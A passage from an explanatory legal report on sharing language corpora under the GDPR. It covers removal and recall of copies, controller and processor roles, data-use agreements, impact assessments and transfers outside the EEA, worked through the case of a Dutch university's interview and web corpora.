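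The form of distribution also matters. The Stack v2 contained file identifiers, so users had to obtain the contents separately. The Stack v3 includes the contents, which is more convenient but gives every user a complete copy. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* puts the full corpus at more than 110 terabytes from 224 million repositories. The makers apply removal requests before each patch release. The dataset card does not tell users to replace older copies, though separate access terms could do so.

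People who opt out before collection avoid the problem of recall. The EDPB suggests a list on which people can register their accounts or pages before a crawl, without giving a reason. The holder must keep enough information to recognise their pages, and people must know about the crawl before it happens. A well-publicised list shared by several crawlers would probably reach more people than a separate form for every corpus.

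Finland's Donate Speech campaign gives each donor a deletion code and requires users of the corpus to replace old versions. The code makes a recording easier to find than a scraped post, but the organisers still depend on users to delete their copies.

| Design | Effect on future copies | Effect on copies already taken |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable index | Helps people find their data and request removal | None unless the holder contacts users |
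| Opt-out before collection | Keeps out data that people register in time | None for earlier crawls |
| Required updates, as in The Stack and Donate Speech | New versions omit the data | Works if users comply |
| Identifiers without contents, as in The Stack v2 | Users cannot fetch text that the source has deleted | None for text that users have already fetched |

### The university's notice and copies

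The request form that accompanies the university's notice should ask for a page address or username, and staff should be able to search the text privately for copies. Whenever the university removes pages, it can send the document numbers to the two known recipients and ask them to confirm that they have deleted those pages and anything derived from them. If it released the pages for anonymous download, it could keep only its own version up to date.

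The letter to the speakers can include the new information about recipients. It should also warn them that if they withdraw later, the university cannot undo a quotation that the Canadians have already published.

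## Assigning responsibility and writing the agreements

The Dutch university can ask both recipients to delete the midwife's post, but a Canadian university outside the GDPR may have to comply only if it has promised to. That promise belongs in a contract, and the kind of contract depends on each party's role. A firm that transcribes interviews for the university is a processor and needs a data-processing agreement. Two universities that build a corpus together are joint controllers, and the GDPR requires an arrangement between them. A recipient that uses its copy for its own purposes is an independent controller. The GDPR does not generally prescribe a contract between independent controllers, so the university has to decide what a recipient should promise.

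### What makes a party a controller

A party's role depends on what it actually does. The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020) describe the allocation of roles as "not negotiable". A controller decides the purpose of the processing and its "essential means": which data to use, whose data, for how long, and who gets access. It can let a processor decide practical matters, such as which software to use and the details of security.

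A controller need not see any personal data. If the university hires a firm to crawl certain gardening forums and report how often certain words occur, the university is the controller of that crawl even though it receives only the counts. If the university instead buys counts from a firm that had already crawled the forums on its own initiative, the firm is the sole controller. The EDPB makes the same distinction between two market-research firms.

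When a linguist runs interviews for a university, the controller is normally the university rather than the linguist. The EDPB takes this position in its draft research guidelines, with a possible exception for a researcher who works independently of any institution. A publisher does not become the controller of a transcript by owning its copyright.

### One example of each relationship

Paragraphs 16 to 20 of the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines apply these ideas to training data. If an AI developer pays another firm to scrape the web and gives it documented instructions on the sources and types of data, the developer is the controller and the scraping firm may be its processor.

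In the EDPB's example of joint controllers, two organisations decide together to develop a model. One scrapes the text and the other trains the model, but they choose the collection criteria together. Both are responsible for the scraping and the training, even though each does only one.

The draft research guidelines give an example of independent controllers that is close to the university's situation. In it, a public university runs a database of pseudonymised health data from hospitals, and a pharmaceutical company retrieves some of the data to combine with results from its own clinical trials. The university decides what the database contains and who may use it on what terms, while the company decides what to retrieve and why. The EDPB considers them independent controllers, even though the university imposes strict rules on use and forbids disclosure to third parties. A corpus holder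 can therefore attach conditions to a copy without becoming jointly responsible for the recipient's research.

The holder and the recipient might instead be joint controllers if they planned the processing together. This could apply to the crawl if the US company had helped the university choose the 40,000 sites so that both could use the crawl. The EDPB asks whether each party takes part in deciding the purpose and means, and an important sign is that the processing could not happen without both. Mutual benefit is not enough, since nearly every commercial deal benefits both sides.

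### Classifying the parties around a corpus

| Party | Usual role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that crawls sites the university has chosen | Processor | It keeps a copy to sell to others |
| Transcription firm | Processor | It uses the recordings to improve its own speech recogniser |
| Annotators employed by the university | No separate role, because they act under the university's authority | An outside annotation company is usually a processor |
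| Cloud host | Processor, even if it stores only encrypted files | It uses the files for its own purposes |
| Platform that publishes datasets | Often a processor for storing the files, but a controller for its users' accounts | It exploits the uploaded content for its own ends |
| Consortium partner | Joint controller, if it helps decide the purpose and essential means | It only funds or advises the project, or only follows instructions |
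| Recipient | Independent controller | It only carries out an analysis that the university has specified |

A cloud host often offers standard terms and refuses to negotiate them. Its customer is still the controller, because it chose the service for its own purposes. If the terms are inadequate, the university therefore can't use the host's refusal to negotiate as an excuse.

Publishing platforms are harder to classify. In *Russmedia* (case C-492/23, 2025), the Court of Justice held that the operator of an online marketplace was a controller of the personal data in an advertisement posted by a user. The operator had published the advertisement for its own commercial purposes. A platform that promotes uploaded datasets to attract customers might face the same argument, though a dataset repository differs from an advertising marketplace in many ways. Whether or not the platform is a controller,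 the uploader remains responsible for its decision to publish.

### Why the label "processor" is not enough

The US company wants to train its own assistant, so it would be deciding the purpose of the processing. Article 28(10) of the GDPR would therefore treat it as a controller for that processing, even if it had signed a data-processing agreement as the university's processor. It would then need its own legal basis, which a processor doesn't need because it works under the controller's. The university would have disclosed the pages to another controller, possibly without a legal basis for doing so.

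The same problem can arise with a supplier that acts on the university's behalf. Suppose a transcription firm's standard terms let it keep recordings "to improve our services". The firm would be a processor when it transcribed an interview and a controller when it trained its speech recogniser on the speaker's voice. The university should strike out that term before it sends any audio.

The CNIL also considers a supplier to be a controller if the customer gives it only a goal and the supplier designs the AI system itself.

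### The data-processing agreement

Article 28 requires a written contract (which can be electronic) or another binding legal act. It must describe the subject and duration of the work, its nature and purpose, the types of data, the people concerned, and the controller's rights and duties. It must also contain the eight clauses in the table. The EDPB warns against just copying the clauses from the GDPR and wants the parties to set out how they will meet each one. The right-hand column gives possible terms, with illustrative time limits, for a firm that transcribes the university's interviews.

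| Clause in Article 28(3) | Possible term for the transcription firm |
|---|---|
| (a) Follow documented instructions, including on transfers | Transcribe the listed files in the agreed style, store them only in Europe, and train no software on them |
| (b) Bind staff to confidentiality | Each transcriber signs an undertaking before receiving audio |
| (c) Take the security measures in Article 32 | Encrypt all files and keep none on private laptops |
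| (d) Follow the rules on engaging other processors | Name the speech-recognition service it uses and give 30 days' notice of any change |
| (e) Help the controller answer people's requests | Find and delete one speaker's files within five working days |
| (f) Help with security, breaches and impact assessments | Report a lost or leaked file within 24 hours |
| (g) Delete or return the data at the end | Delete audio and drafts 30 days after the university accepts the transcripts |
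| (h) Provide evidence of compliance and allow audits | Supply deletion logs and admit an inspector |

The 24-hour limit leaves the university time to meet its own deadline. A controller must report a breach to the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The GDPR sets no fixed number of hours for the processor.

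Clause (d) matters because many transcription firms send audio to another company's speech recogniser. The firm must impose the same data-protection duties on that company, and it remains fully liable to the university if the company fails to meet them. The firm must also tell the university at once if it thinks one of the university's instructions breaks data-protection law.

Even with a signed contract, the university may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and the EDPB suggests considering their expertise, reliability and resources. The parties can use standard terms adopted by the European Commission or a national authority, which are separate from the standard contractual clauses for transfers.

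### The joint-controller arrangement

Suppose the Dutch university and a Flemish one plan a new round of interviews together. Article 26 requires them to agree openly on who does what, particularly who informs the speakers and who answers their requests. They may name a single contact point, and they must make the essence of the arrangement available to the speakers.

The GDPR does not specify what legal form the agreement must take, but the EDPB recommends a binding document that also covers the legal basis, security, breaches, impact assessments, processors, transfers and contact with the authorities. In this case, the Dutch partner could keep the consent forms and handle withdrawals, while the Flemish partner stored the audio and reported any breach. Both would have to approve any new recipient. They should also agree on what happens to each copy if one partner leaves, since a research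 corpus often outlasts the project that funded it.

Each partner needs its own legal basis, and the division of work does not limit the speakers' rights. A speaker can send her request to either university regardless of what the two have agreed, so their arrangement should require each to forward requests to the other within a few days. The arrangement does not bind the authorities either.

As in *Fashion ID*, joint responsibility covers only what the partners decide together. If a Flemish phonetician later uses the recordings for a separate study of vowels, the Flemish university alone is the controller for that study. The university would need to check whether the speakers' consent or the research rules cover the new use.

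### What to put in a data-use agreement

The safeguards that support sharing with an independent controller often depend on what the recipient does after delivery. A data-use agreement turns these safeguards into duties that the holder can enforce. The Cambridge Law Corpus is a useful model, although it operates under the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR. *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (Östling, Sargeant and colleagues, 2023) describes the first release, which contained 258,146 court judgments. A later article with the same title (Steffek and Sargeant, 2025) reports that the corpus had grown to more than 320,000 judgments by January 2025.

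British judgments are public and usually name the parties. The project nevertheless gives the corpus only to researchers, and asks those at universities for a research plan, ethical approval and acceptance of its terms. Östling and colleagues explain that approved users download the complete corpus as a single file. After that, the project depends largely on users to keep their promises.

**Permitted purposes.** The Cambridge terms allow academic research but not commercial use. An agreement for more sensitive material should name the project, because a company could call its product development "research". The university could attach the Canadian linguists' research plan to the agreement and require a new request for any other study.

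**No re-identification.** Cambridge users may not do research that identifies people, companies or similar bodies. The judgments already contain names, so this rule can only restrict how researchers use them. For coded interviews, the ban should cover trying to identify a speaker, linking the interviews to other data for that purpose, and contacting the speaker. A linguist who recognises someone by accident should have to keep the name to herself and tell the university if the passage makes other speakers easy to recognise.

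**No onward sharing.** The agreement should list the people who may use the data and require permission to add others. A ban on giving copies to "third parties" is too vague, because a linguist might not realize that a co-author at another university is one. The agreement should also cover online services, since pasting a transcript into a commercial chatbot sends it to another company. If the recipient needs a cloud host, the agreement can allow one that works only on the recipient's instructions.

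The security clause should state where the recipient keeps the files, how it encrypts them and who can open them. A recipient not subject to the GDPR may have no legal duty to report a leak to the university or to a European authority, so the agreement should set a deadline for reporting any leak to the university.

Cambridge users guarantee that they will remove data on request. The Dutch university should add a deadline, such as 14 days, and require written confirmation. The clause must also cover sentence collections, translations and other files derived from the deleted page, and require the recipient to keep the university's document numbers in those files.

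Linguists have to quote examples, so a complete ban on publishing excerpts would make the corpus much less useful. Under the Cambridge rule, research outputs must never identify a person. The university could allow excerpts of up to 30 words if they contain no names or sensitive information and a web search does not find the source. If the linguists need a longer passage, they could ask for permission.

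Rules for trained models are harder to write because a model is not just another copy of the text. Östling and colleagues list pre-training language models among the possible uses of their corpus, and apply the ban on identifying people to research outputs in any format. A published model that reproduced a litigant's name and medical history would presumably break that rule. An agreement should settle whether the recipient may train a model, whether it may publish the model, and how it must first test for memorised passages. It should also say what happens to a finished model when the university asks for a deletion. Otherwise, the recipient could argue that the duty to delete covers only the dataset. The university could adopt Donate Speech's condition that a model may be kept only if nobody can restore personal data from it, provided that somebody tests whether the model meets it.

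**Audit.** Article 28 requires a processor's contract to let the controller audit it. The GDPR gives a controller no such right over another independent controller. A university that shares a corpus with a linguistics department in Canada is unlikely to inspect the department in person, so a yearly list of users and a signed statement would be more realistic. If the recipient is a company training a commercial model, the university could ask for a report from an independent auditor.

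**Termination.** The agreement needs an end date, a duty to delete the data and a list of what the recipient may keep, such as published results. Some promises, including the ban on re-identification, should continue after the agreement ends. The university should be able to end the agreement early if the recipient breaks it. The parties should agree which country's courts will hear a dispute, though enforcing a Dutch judgment overseas may be slow and expensive.

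### What a contract cannot do

A contract cannot create a legal basis. Even if the US company promises to protect every diagnosis in the web corpus, the university still needs an Article 9 exception before sharing the diagnoses. The CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), a guidance sheet on reusing datasets, explains that a clause requiring the supplier to obtain consent does not prove that people gave it. The recipient must be able to produce evidence of consent, so the contract can require the supplier to keep that evidence and hand it over.

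A contract also binds only those who agree to it. If a Canadian researcher put the transcripts on a public website, the university could take action against the Canadian university, but the contract would not bind anyone who downloaded them. The GDPR and copyright law might still apply to that person. A promise not to identify anyone cannot make personal data anonymous, as the EDPB's draft on anonymisation makes clear.

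### Why an open licence settles only copyright

Many corpora carry a Creative Commons licence, a standard public permission to reuse a work. *The Legislation Game* (Kamocki, 2024), a course on the law of AI, describes the four conditions such a licence can include: credit the author, share adaptations on the same terms, make no adaptations, and make no commercial use. These conditions govern the use of copyrighted work. They do not protect the people whom the text describes, and the copyright owner cannot consent on their behalf.

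The Creative Commons 4.0 licences do not cover privacy rights, and the British government's Open Government Licence does not cover personal data. Östling and colleagues report that the Open Government Licence covers the copyright in the judgments in their Cambridge Law Corpus, but they restrict access to the corpus because the judgments contain information about people.

An open licence also fits poorly with several duties under the GDPR. It normally lets anyone reuse the text indefinitely, while a controller needs a specific purpose and may later have to delete somebody's data. If the university put such a licence on its web corpus, some users would probably take it as permission to use the text however they like. The university couldn't license most of the pages anyway, because other people own the copyright.

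A data-use agreement that bans recipients from passing on the university's corpus might break the licence for the Wikipedia pages in it. Wikipedia's text carries a share-alike licence, which stops redistributors from adding terms that restrict the licensed uses. The university could leave those pages out, since recipients can get them directly from Wikipedia.

Some older corpora have restrictive licences that resemble data-use agreements. The BNC2014 project lets anyone who accepts its licence obtain its corpus of transcribed British conversations for non-commercial research. VARIENG, a research unit in Helsinki, says that users of ARCHER, a corpus of historical English, must sign an agreement on paper, may do only non-profit research and may not pass the texts on. Both sets of terms refer to copyright, and a copyright owner could relax them, but the owner's permission would not settle whether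 sharing the speakers' personal data was lawful.

### What the recipient has to check

A recipient cannot simply assume that a dataset is lawful because a university published it. The CNIL recommends four checks before reuse:

- The description of the dataset names its source.
- The dataset does not obviously result from a crime, and no authority has ordered its deletion or banned its use.
- Nothing raises glaring doubts about its lawfulness, and the documentation explains sufficiently how the data were collected.
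- The dataset contains no special-category data or data about criminal offences. If it does, the recipient makes further checks.

The CNIL considers these checks generally sufficient for training an AI system if the developer follows the rest of its advice. The recipient does not have to investigate whether the publisher met every GDPR duty, but it must look further if someone whose data is in the dataset reports a problem. The CNIL adds that minor failings by the publisher do not automatically make the reuse unlawful. Knowingly using an obviously illegal dataset is more serious and can be a criminal offence in France.

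The university's web corpus would fail the fourth check, because the filters will have missed some diagnoses and court reports. The recipient would have to find out which exceptions cover them. For sensitive data, the CNIL mainly suggests checking for explicit consent or for information that people clearly made public themselves, though neither is likely to cover a whole crawl.

When a dataset comes directly from a third party, the CNIL recommends an agreement even though the GDPR does not explicitly require one. A recipient in contact with the supplier can ask questions, which makes it harder to plead ignorance later. The agreement should describe the source and context of the data, the supplier's legal basis, any impact assessment, what the supplier told data subjects, and any guarantees that the sharing is lawful.

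The Cambridge project received its judgments from the company CourtCorrect under a licence agreement. According to Östling and colleagues, the company confirmed that the cases were already public, came from at least three public sources and had been "legally obtained", and that it could not restrict the project's use of them. These assurances adequately cover the origin of the data and the project's freedom to use them, but they would be less helpful to a recipient that needed to know the supplier's legal basis or what the people in the cases had been told.

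### When the university needs an impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before processing likely to put people at high risk. Large-scale processing of special-category or criminal-offence data always requires one. Guidelines from 2017, which the EDPB has endorsed, list nine signs of high risk, such as sensitive data, vulnerable people and new technology. Two of them are usually enough to require an assessment.

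The assessment covers the planned processing and its purpose, whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, the risks, and the measures against them. The controller must consult its data-protection officer if it has one and, where appropriate, ask the people concerned or their representatives for their views. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the controller must consult the authority before starting the processing (Article 36).

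The web corpus clearly needs an assessment, given its size and the sensitive information left in it. The GDPR does not define "large scale", so the university might argue that 600 interviews fall below it. But long life stories that mention illnesses and family conflicts still carry considerable risk, and an assessment takes little work compared with recording 400 hours of interviews. One assessment may cover similar operations with similar risks, but training a commercial assistant and studying syntax are too different to share one. Each recipient that is subject to the GDPR also has to consider whether it needs its own.

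The university should assess the delivery as well as the crawl, because the Italian authority faulted GEDI's assessment on this point. The assessment should cover what happens if a recipient ignores a deletion notice. The EDPB lists publishing the assessment among the measures that can protect people whom a controller does not inform individually. The university could publish it without the details that would help an attacker.

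### Agreements for the university's two requests

The Canadian university would be an independent controller of its copies. It should sign the data-use agreement as an institution, because one linguist's promise may be of little use after she changes jobs. The agreement could limit the use to the syntax project for five years, name the researchers and require deletion by document number within 14 days. It should allow short quotations but prohibit publishing a model trained on the interviews, which the syntax project does not need. A separate annex could cover the masked web pages, so that their terms, including stricter search checks for quotations, are not confused with those for the interviews.

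The US company would also be an independent controller, even if it signed as a processor. The university should offer it only the smaller collection of pages that seldom mention people. The agreement could permit the company to train one Dutch assistant and ban resale, sharing with sister companies and searches for individuals. The company would have to test the assistant for memorised personal data before release and give the university an independent auditor's report.

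If some speakers consent to commercial training, the company will need evidence of that consent for their transcripts. The university could keep the signed forms and supply a list of speaker codes with the date and wording of each consent. If the company instead proposed a joint study of Dutch dialects, the two would have to decide whether they were choosing its purpose and methods together. If they were, they would need a joint-controller arrangement for the study and a separate agreement for anything the company did with the transcripts for its own purposes.

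## Transferring a corpus outside the European Economic Area

Under both agreements, personal data would leave the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Chapter V of the GDPR sets conditions for such transfers. These conditions apply in addition to the requirement for a legal basis.

### When sharing counts as a transfer

The GDPR does not define a transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) fill the gap with three criteria, and a transfer has to meet all of them:

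1. A controller or processor (the "exporter") is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the data, or makes them available, to another controller or processor (the "importer").
3. The importer is outside the EEA, whether or not the GDPR applies to it.

The US company might fall under the GDPR because it sells its assistant in the Netherlands, but delivering the pages to it would still be a transfer. The EDPB explains that foreign law may give a government excessive access to data held abroad, and that people and authorities in Europe may find it hard to enforce the GDPR there.

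Sending a file is the clearest example of a transfer. Remote access is also a transfer, even if the foreign user only sees the text on a screen. The EDPB's examples of making data available include creating an account and supplying the password to a file. Letting a Canadian linguist remotely read the interviews on a server in Utrecht is therefore a transfer to her university.

A transfer requires an exporter and a separate importer. If an employee of the Dutch university opens the corpus on her laptop at a conference in Toronto, there is no importer, because she is still part of the university. The university must still protect the laptop, since the rest of the GDPR applies wherever its staff work. If a speaker uploads her own recording to a US company's website, there is no exporter.

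Storing the corpus with a cloud provider outside the EEA is a transfer. Many European data centres belong to subsidiaries of US companies, and the EDPB does not count storage there as a transfer if the data stay in the EU and nobody outside, including the parent company, has access. But a US authority might order the subsidiary to hand over files, and if the subsidiary complied, the disclosure would be a transfer. The university has to consider this possibility before choosing a host. It could encrypt the files and keep the keys itself, but this works only for storage, not if the host's computers have to process the text.

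### Publishing on the web

Bodil Lindqvist, a parish worker in Sweden, made web pages about 18 of her colleagues and mentioned that one had injured her foot. In *Lindqvist* (case C-101/01, 2003), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had processed personal data, including health data, but had not transferred them to third countries, even though people there could read the pages.

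The 1995 directive contained no rules for the internet, so the Court would not presume that its drafters had meant "transfer" to cover web pages like hers. It also noted that the pages were not sent to anyone automatically, and a reader abroad had to fetch them from the hosting provider. Finally, if every upload were a transfer to every country with internet access, the member states would have to keep personal data off the internet whenever even one of those countries lacked adequate protection.

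The ruling is narrow. It concerned an individual whose hosting provider was established in the EU, and according to Mondaq's *The First ECJ Interpretation of the Data Privacy Directive*, the Court did not decide whether the provider itself had made a transfer. The EDPB mentions the case only in a footnote, as a ruling under the former directive.

It is uncertain whether the same reasoning protects a Dutch corpus that anyone can download from a Dutch server. The legislature was familiar with the web by 2016 and still wrote no special rule for publishing on it, which could be read as acceptance of *Lindqvist*. The argument about keeping all personal data off the internet also remains as strong as it was. But a university that offers developers worldwide a file of 10 million pages is in a different position from someone with a home page about her parish, so a holder would be unwise to rely on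 the ruling alone. The ruling does not help a holder that uploads the corpus to a platform with a US operator, such as Hugging Face, because giving the files to that operator is already a transfer.

Under *Lindqvist*, a holder that lets everybody download a corpus may make no transfer, even though a holder that vets applicants and opens accounts for them makes one whenever it approves someone abroad. This is a poor reason to choose open access, because the open holder still needs a legal basis and the EDPB expects controllers to consider risks such as foreign government access even where Chapter V does not apply.

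### Adequacy decisions

The simplest route for a transfer is an adequacy decision under Article 45, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law. The exporter then needs no further safeguards for the transfer. A decision can also cover only a territory or one sector of a country (Rijo, *Explaining data adequacy*, 2026). The European Commission lists the current decisions in *Data protection adequacy for non-EU countries*.

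The European Commission's 2001 adequacy decision for Canada covers only recipients subject to the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the federal privacy law for private-sector organisations that handle personal information in the course of commercial activities. Public universities are generally subject to their province's public-sector privacy law, and studying Dutch syntax is not a commercial activity. The decision therefore almost certainly does not cover linguists at a Canadian public university who want transcripts of recorded Dutch speech for that purpose. It would probably cover a Canadian company that wanted the same transcripts to build a speech recogniser, though the company would find it much harder to establish a legal basis.

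The US decision is partial too. It covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

To join and stay in the Framework, an organisation must certify to the US Department of Commerce every year that it follows a set of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces these principles for most members. Only organisations under the authority of the FTC or the Department of Transportation can join, which excludes most US universities. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the Framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026.

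Under one of the principles, members generally do not have to apply the rules on notice, choice and onward transfer to publicly available information, such as web text, unless the European sender indicates that restrictions apply. A university that sends web pages to a member should therefore state the restrictions in its data-use agreement.

The Framework is the third arrangement of its kind. The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 (*Schrems I*) and Privacy Shield in 2020 (*Schrems II*). WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes the rulings to US surveillance practices that fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress. The United States responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which limits what its intelligence agencies may do. A regulation by the Attorney General also created a Data Protection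 Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans, as eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* explains. The Commission adopted its new decision on this basis in July 2023.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court to annul that decision. According to a summary by Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC, he argued that the review court depends on the executive and that US agencies collect data in bulk without prior authorisation from a court or independent authority. The General Court dismissed his action in *Latombe v Commission* (case T-553/23) on 3 September 2025. It found that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges did not threaten that court's independence, and that judicial review after bulk collection was sufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Proteção de dados*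 (2025), specifies that the General Court confirmed that protection was adequate on the date the Commission adopted its decision.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. Two concern whether the review court is independent and whether it was properly established by law. The other two concern prior authorisation for bulk collection and the President's power to update the permitted objectives of that collection in secret. As of 19 November 2026, according to Duball, Latombe was still waiting for a ruling.

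On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court weakened another part of the arrangement by holding in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb argues that the Commission should withdraw its decision because EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection and the decision relies on the FTC 259 times. Talus (2026) took a milder line in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter she wrote as chair of the EDPB, and asked the Commission to assess the effect closely.

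US and EU officials both defend the Framework. Duball quotes Alex Greenstein, the Framework's director at the Department of Commerce, as seeing no "practical impact". He says the FTC must still enforce companies' commitments, and a complaint goes through the company, an independent recourse body and arbitration before it reaches the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission says an assessment is under way, and the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the Framework, not government access to data.

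Greenstein explains why people will seldom need the FTC, but does not show that the FTC is independent. The European Commission's decision cites the FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal, which no longer exists. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the power to dismiss them is enough to rule out oversight comparable to the European standard. It is more doubtful whether the ruling also undermines the review court. IAPP's *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, an opinion piece from an association of privacy professionals, argues that it does not.

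Latombe's appeal may not settle these questions, since the General Court judged US law as it stood in 2023. A new case could raise them, and Max Schrems said in August that his legal team was drafting one. Exporters may rely on the adequacy decision until the Court of Justice annuls it or the Commission suspends or repeals it. But the Court of Justice allowed no transition period when it struck down Privacy Shield in 2020, so a project lasting several years needs a second transfer tool ready.

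### Standard contractual clauses

When no adequacy decision covers a transfer, most exporters use standard contractual clauses, one of the "appropriate safeguards" in Article 46. The current set dates from June 2021 and has four modules for different combinations of the parties' roles.

| Module | Exporter | Importer | Example with a corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Controller | Controller | The university gives Canadian linguists transcripts for their own study |
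| Two | Controller | Processor | The university sends recordings to a transcription firm in India |
| Three | Processor | Processor | A Dutch transcription firm sends the audio on to a US speech-recognition service |
| Four | Processor | Controller | A Dutch annotation firm returns labelled transcripts to the Canadian university that hired it |

The parties may not change the clauses, but they may add terms that do not contradict them. The university can therefore combine Module One with its data-use agreement. Under Module One, the importer may normally use the data only for the purpose stated in an annex. It must keep the data secure, report breaches that put people at risk, and answer requests from the people whose data it holds. Those people can enforce many of the clauses even though they are not parties to the contract. The importer may pass the data to someone else outside the EU only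 under limited conditions, for instance if that party also accepts the clauses. Publishing the transcripts for anyone to download would not meet these conditions.

The Commission designed the standard contractual clauses for importers whose processing does not fall under the GDPR, since some of the clauses would otherwise only repeat duties that the GDPR already imposes. If the GDPR applies to the US company's processing, the existing modules do not formally fit. In 2024 the Commission announced plans for a separate set of clauses for importers subject to the GDPR, and an exporter should check whether the Commission has adopted them.

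Transferring data without any tool in the meantime is risky. The Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €290 million in 2024 for transferring drivers' data to its US headquarters. Uber had stopped using the clauses in August 2021 and had no other valid tool for more than two years. Signing Module One despite the poor fit would at least give people enforceable rights, though it would not remove the legal doubt.

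### Assessing the law of the destination

A contract between a university and a company does not bind the company's government. In *Schrems II* (case C-311/18, 2020), which concerned Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States, the Court of Justice upheld an earlier version of the standard contractual clauses but required the exporter to check whether the destination country's law allows the importer to comply with them. If it does not, the exporter must add measures that restore protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU, or stop sending the data.

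The exporter first finds out which laws let public authorities demand the data, whether those laws apply to the importer, and how the authorities use them. It then decides whether extra measures would help, and it must repeat the assessment when the law changes. Under the EDPB's 2020 recommendations, an exporter may proceed despite a problematic law if it can document that it has no reason to believe the authorities will apply the law to these data in practice.

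Encryption, the best-known extra measure, protects a training corpus on its way to the importer but does little after that, because the importer has to decrypt the files to train a model or study the language. Removing sensitive passages before sending the corpus is more useful, because the importer cannot be made to hand over passages it never received.

For the United States, the main law to assess is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that officials can use the law until March 2027 to compel US technology providers to help with surveillance, and that Congress is considering whether to renew it. A court ruling on Section 702 is still secret, so a European university has to assess the surveillance system with incomplete information. However, the university can draw on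 the Commission's assessment, because the safeguards in the 2022 executive order apply to European data whichever transfer tool the exporter uses.

The clauses are therefore not an entirely independent fallback. If the Framework fails because the FTC has lost its independence, Klingvall is probably right that the clauses survive, because other institutions enforce them. But if Latombe wins on surveillance or the review court, the objection will also apply to data transferred under the clauses. Exporters would then have to solve a problem themselves that the Commission had failed to solve.

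The risk of a transfer also depends on what the corpus contains. An intelligence agency can already crawl a public Dutch cookery forum, so sending a copy of those pages to California adds little risk, except for pages that have since disappeared from the web. Transferring unpublished interviews is riskier, because it may create the first copy the agency can reach.

### Certification

Article 46 also allows transfers based on an approved certification, combined with binding and enforceable commitments by the importer. In April 2026, the EDPB (2026) recognised the criteria of the Europrivacy certification scheme as the first European Data Protection Seal for transfers. Importers outside Europe that are not subject to the GDPR can apply for it.

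The EDPB also opened Europrivacy's general seal to organisations outside Europe that are subject to the GDPR, but that seal demonstrates compliance and is not a transfer tool. The US company could therefore face the same gap as with the clauses. Certification may suit a firm that receives data from many European customers and would otherwise have to satisfy each one separately, but it would be a lot of work for a linguistics department that wants one set of transcripts. The exporter must still assess the law of the destination, as with every tool in Article 46.

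### The exceptions in Article 49

If there is neither an adequacy decision nor appropriate safeguards, Article 49 allows transfers in a few specific situations, such as a legal claim or a medical emergency. Data protection authorities interpret these exceptions narrowly so that they do not become the normal way of sending data abroad.

Of the Article 49 derogations, explicit consent is the most relevant to recorded speech. The speaker must agree to the transfer itself after being told the risks of sending her data to a country without adequate protection. The old consent forms don't meet this standard because they mention neither a country nor any risks. New letters could, but the university would do better to sign the standard contractual clauses and treat consent as an additional safeguard. The clauses continue to protect a speaker's data after the transfer, which consent under Article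 49 does not do.

None of the exceptions fits the web corpus. The university cannot ask the people in it for consent. The exception for public registers covers only registers that the law sets up to inform the public, so it does not extend to every public web page. The last resort, a "compelling" legitimate interest, is available only for transfers that are not repetitive and concern a limited number of people, and the exporter must notify the authority.

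### When the recipient cannot identify anyone

Under *EDPS v SRB*, coded transcripts might be anonymous for the Canadian university. If so, it is unclear whether sending them would still be a transfer of personal data.

The EDPB's criteria support the view that sending a corpus to an organisation outside the European Economic Area would not count as a transfer under the GDPR if that organisation held only anonymous data. The criteria require the importer to be a controller or processor, and such an organisation is neither.

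The EDPB's draft on anonymisation contains a stronger argument for the opposite view. The sender keeps all its GDPR obligations, including those in Chapter V, for data that it can still tie to people. The draft's account of *EDPS v SRB* even describes the disclosure as a transfer of personal data whatever the recipient's perspective, but that passage concerns the duty to inform people, and the Court did not rule on Chapter V. The Commission's decision on the US Framework similarly counts key-coded research data as personal data even if the US recipient never receives the key.

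Sending data abroad also adds parties who might identify someone. The EDPB counts foreign intelligence agencies among them and notes that they may not be bound by the laws that restrain domestic agencies. In one EDPB example, a media company shares coded information with a local authority while the original sources remain on poorly protected servers. The information is anonymous for the authority, which obeys the law, but not for criminals abroad who could intercept it and hack the servers. The university's list of speakers creates the same risk if it is poorly secured.

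It is safer to treat the delivery as a transfer and sign the standard contractual clauses. Replacing names with codes still helps with the assessment of Canadian law, because the EDPB accepts pseudonymisation as an effective supplementary measure if foreign authorities could not identify anyone by combining the data with other information. The ferryman's interview would not meet that condition, even with the names coded.

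### Why open downloads fit badly

Every Article 46 tool that a corpus holder could realistically use requires a known importer that makes binding promises. Someone who clicks a download link signs nothing, and the holder may not know which country that person is in. A licence on the download page does not solve this, because the standard contractual clauses require an identified importer, annexes describing the particular transfer, and an assessment of that importer's local law.

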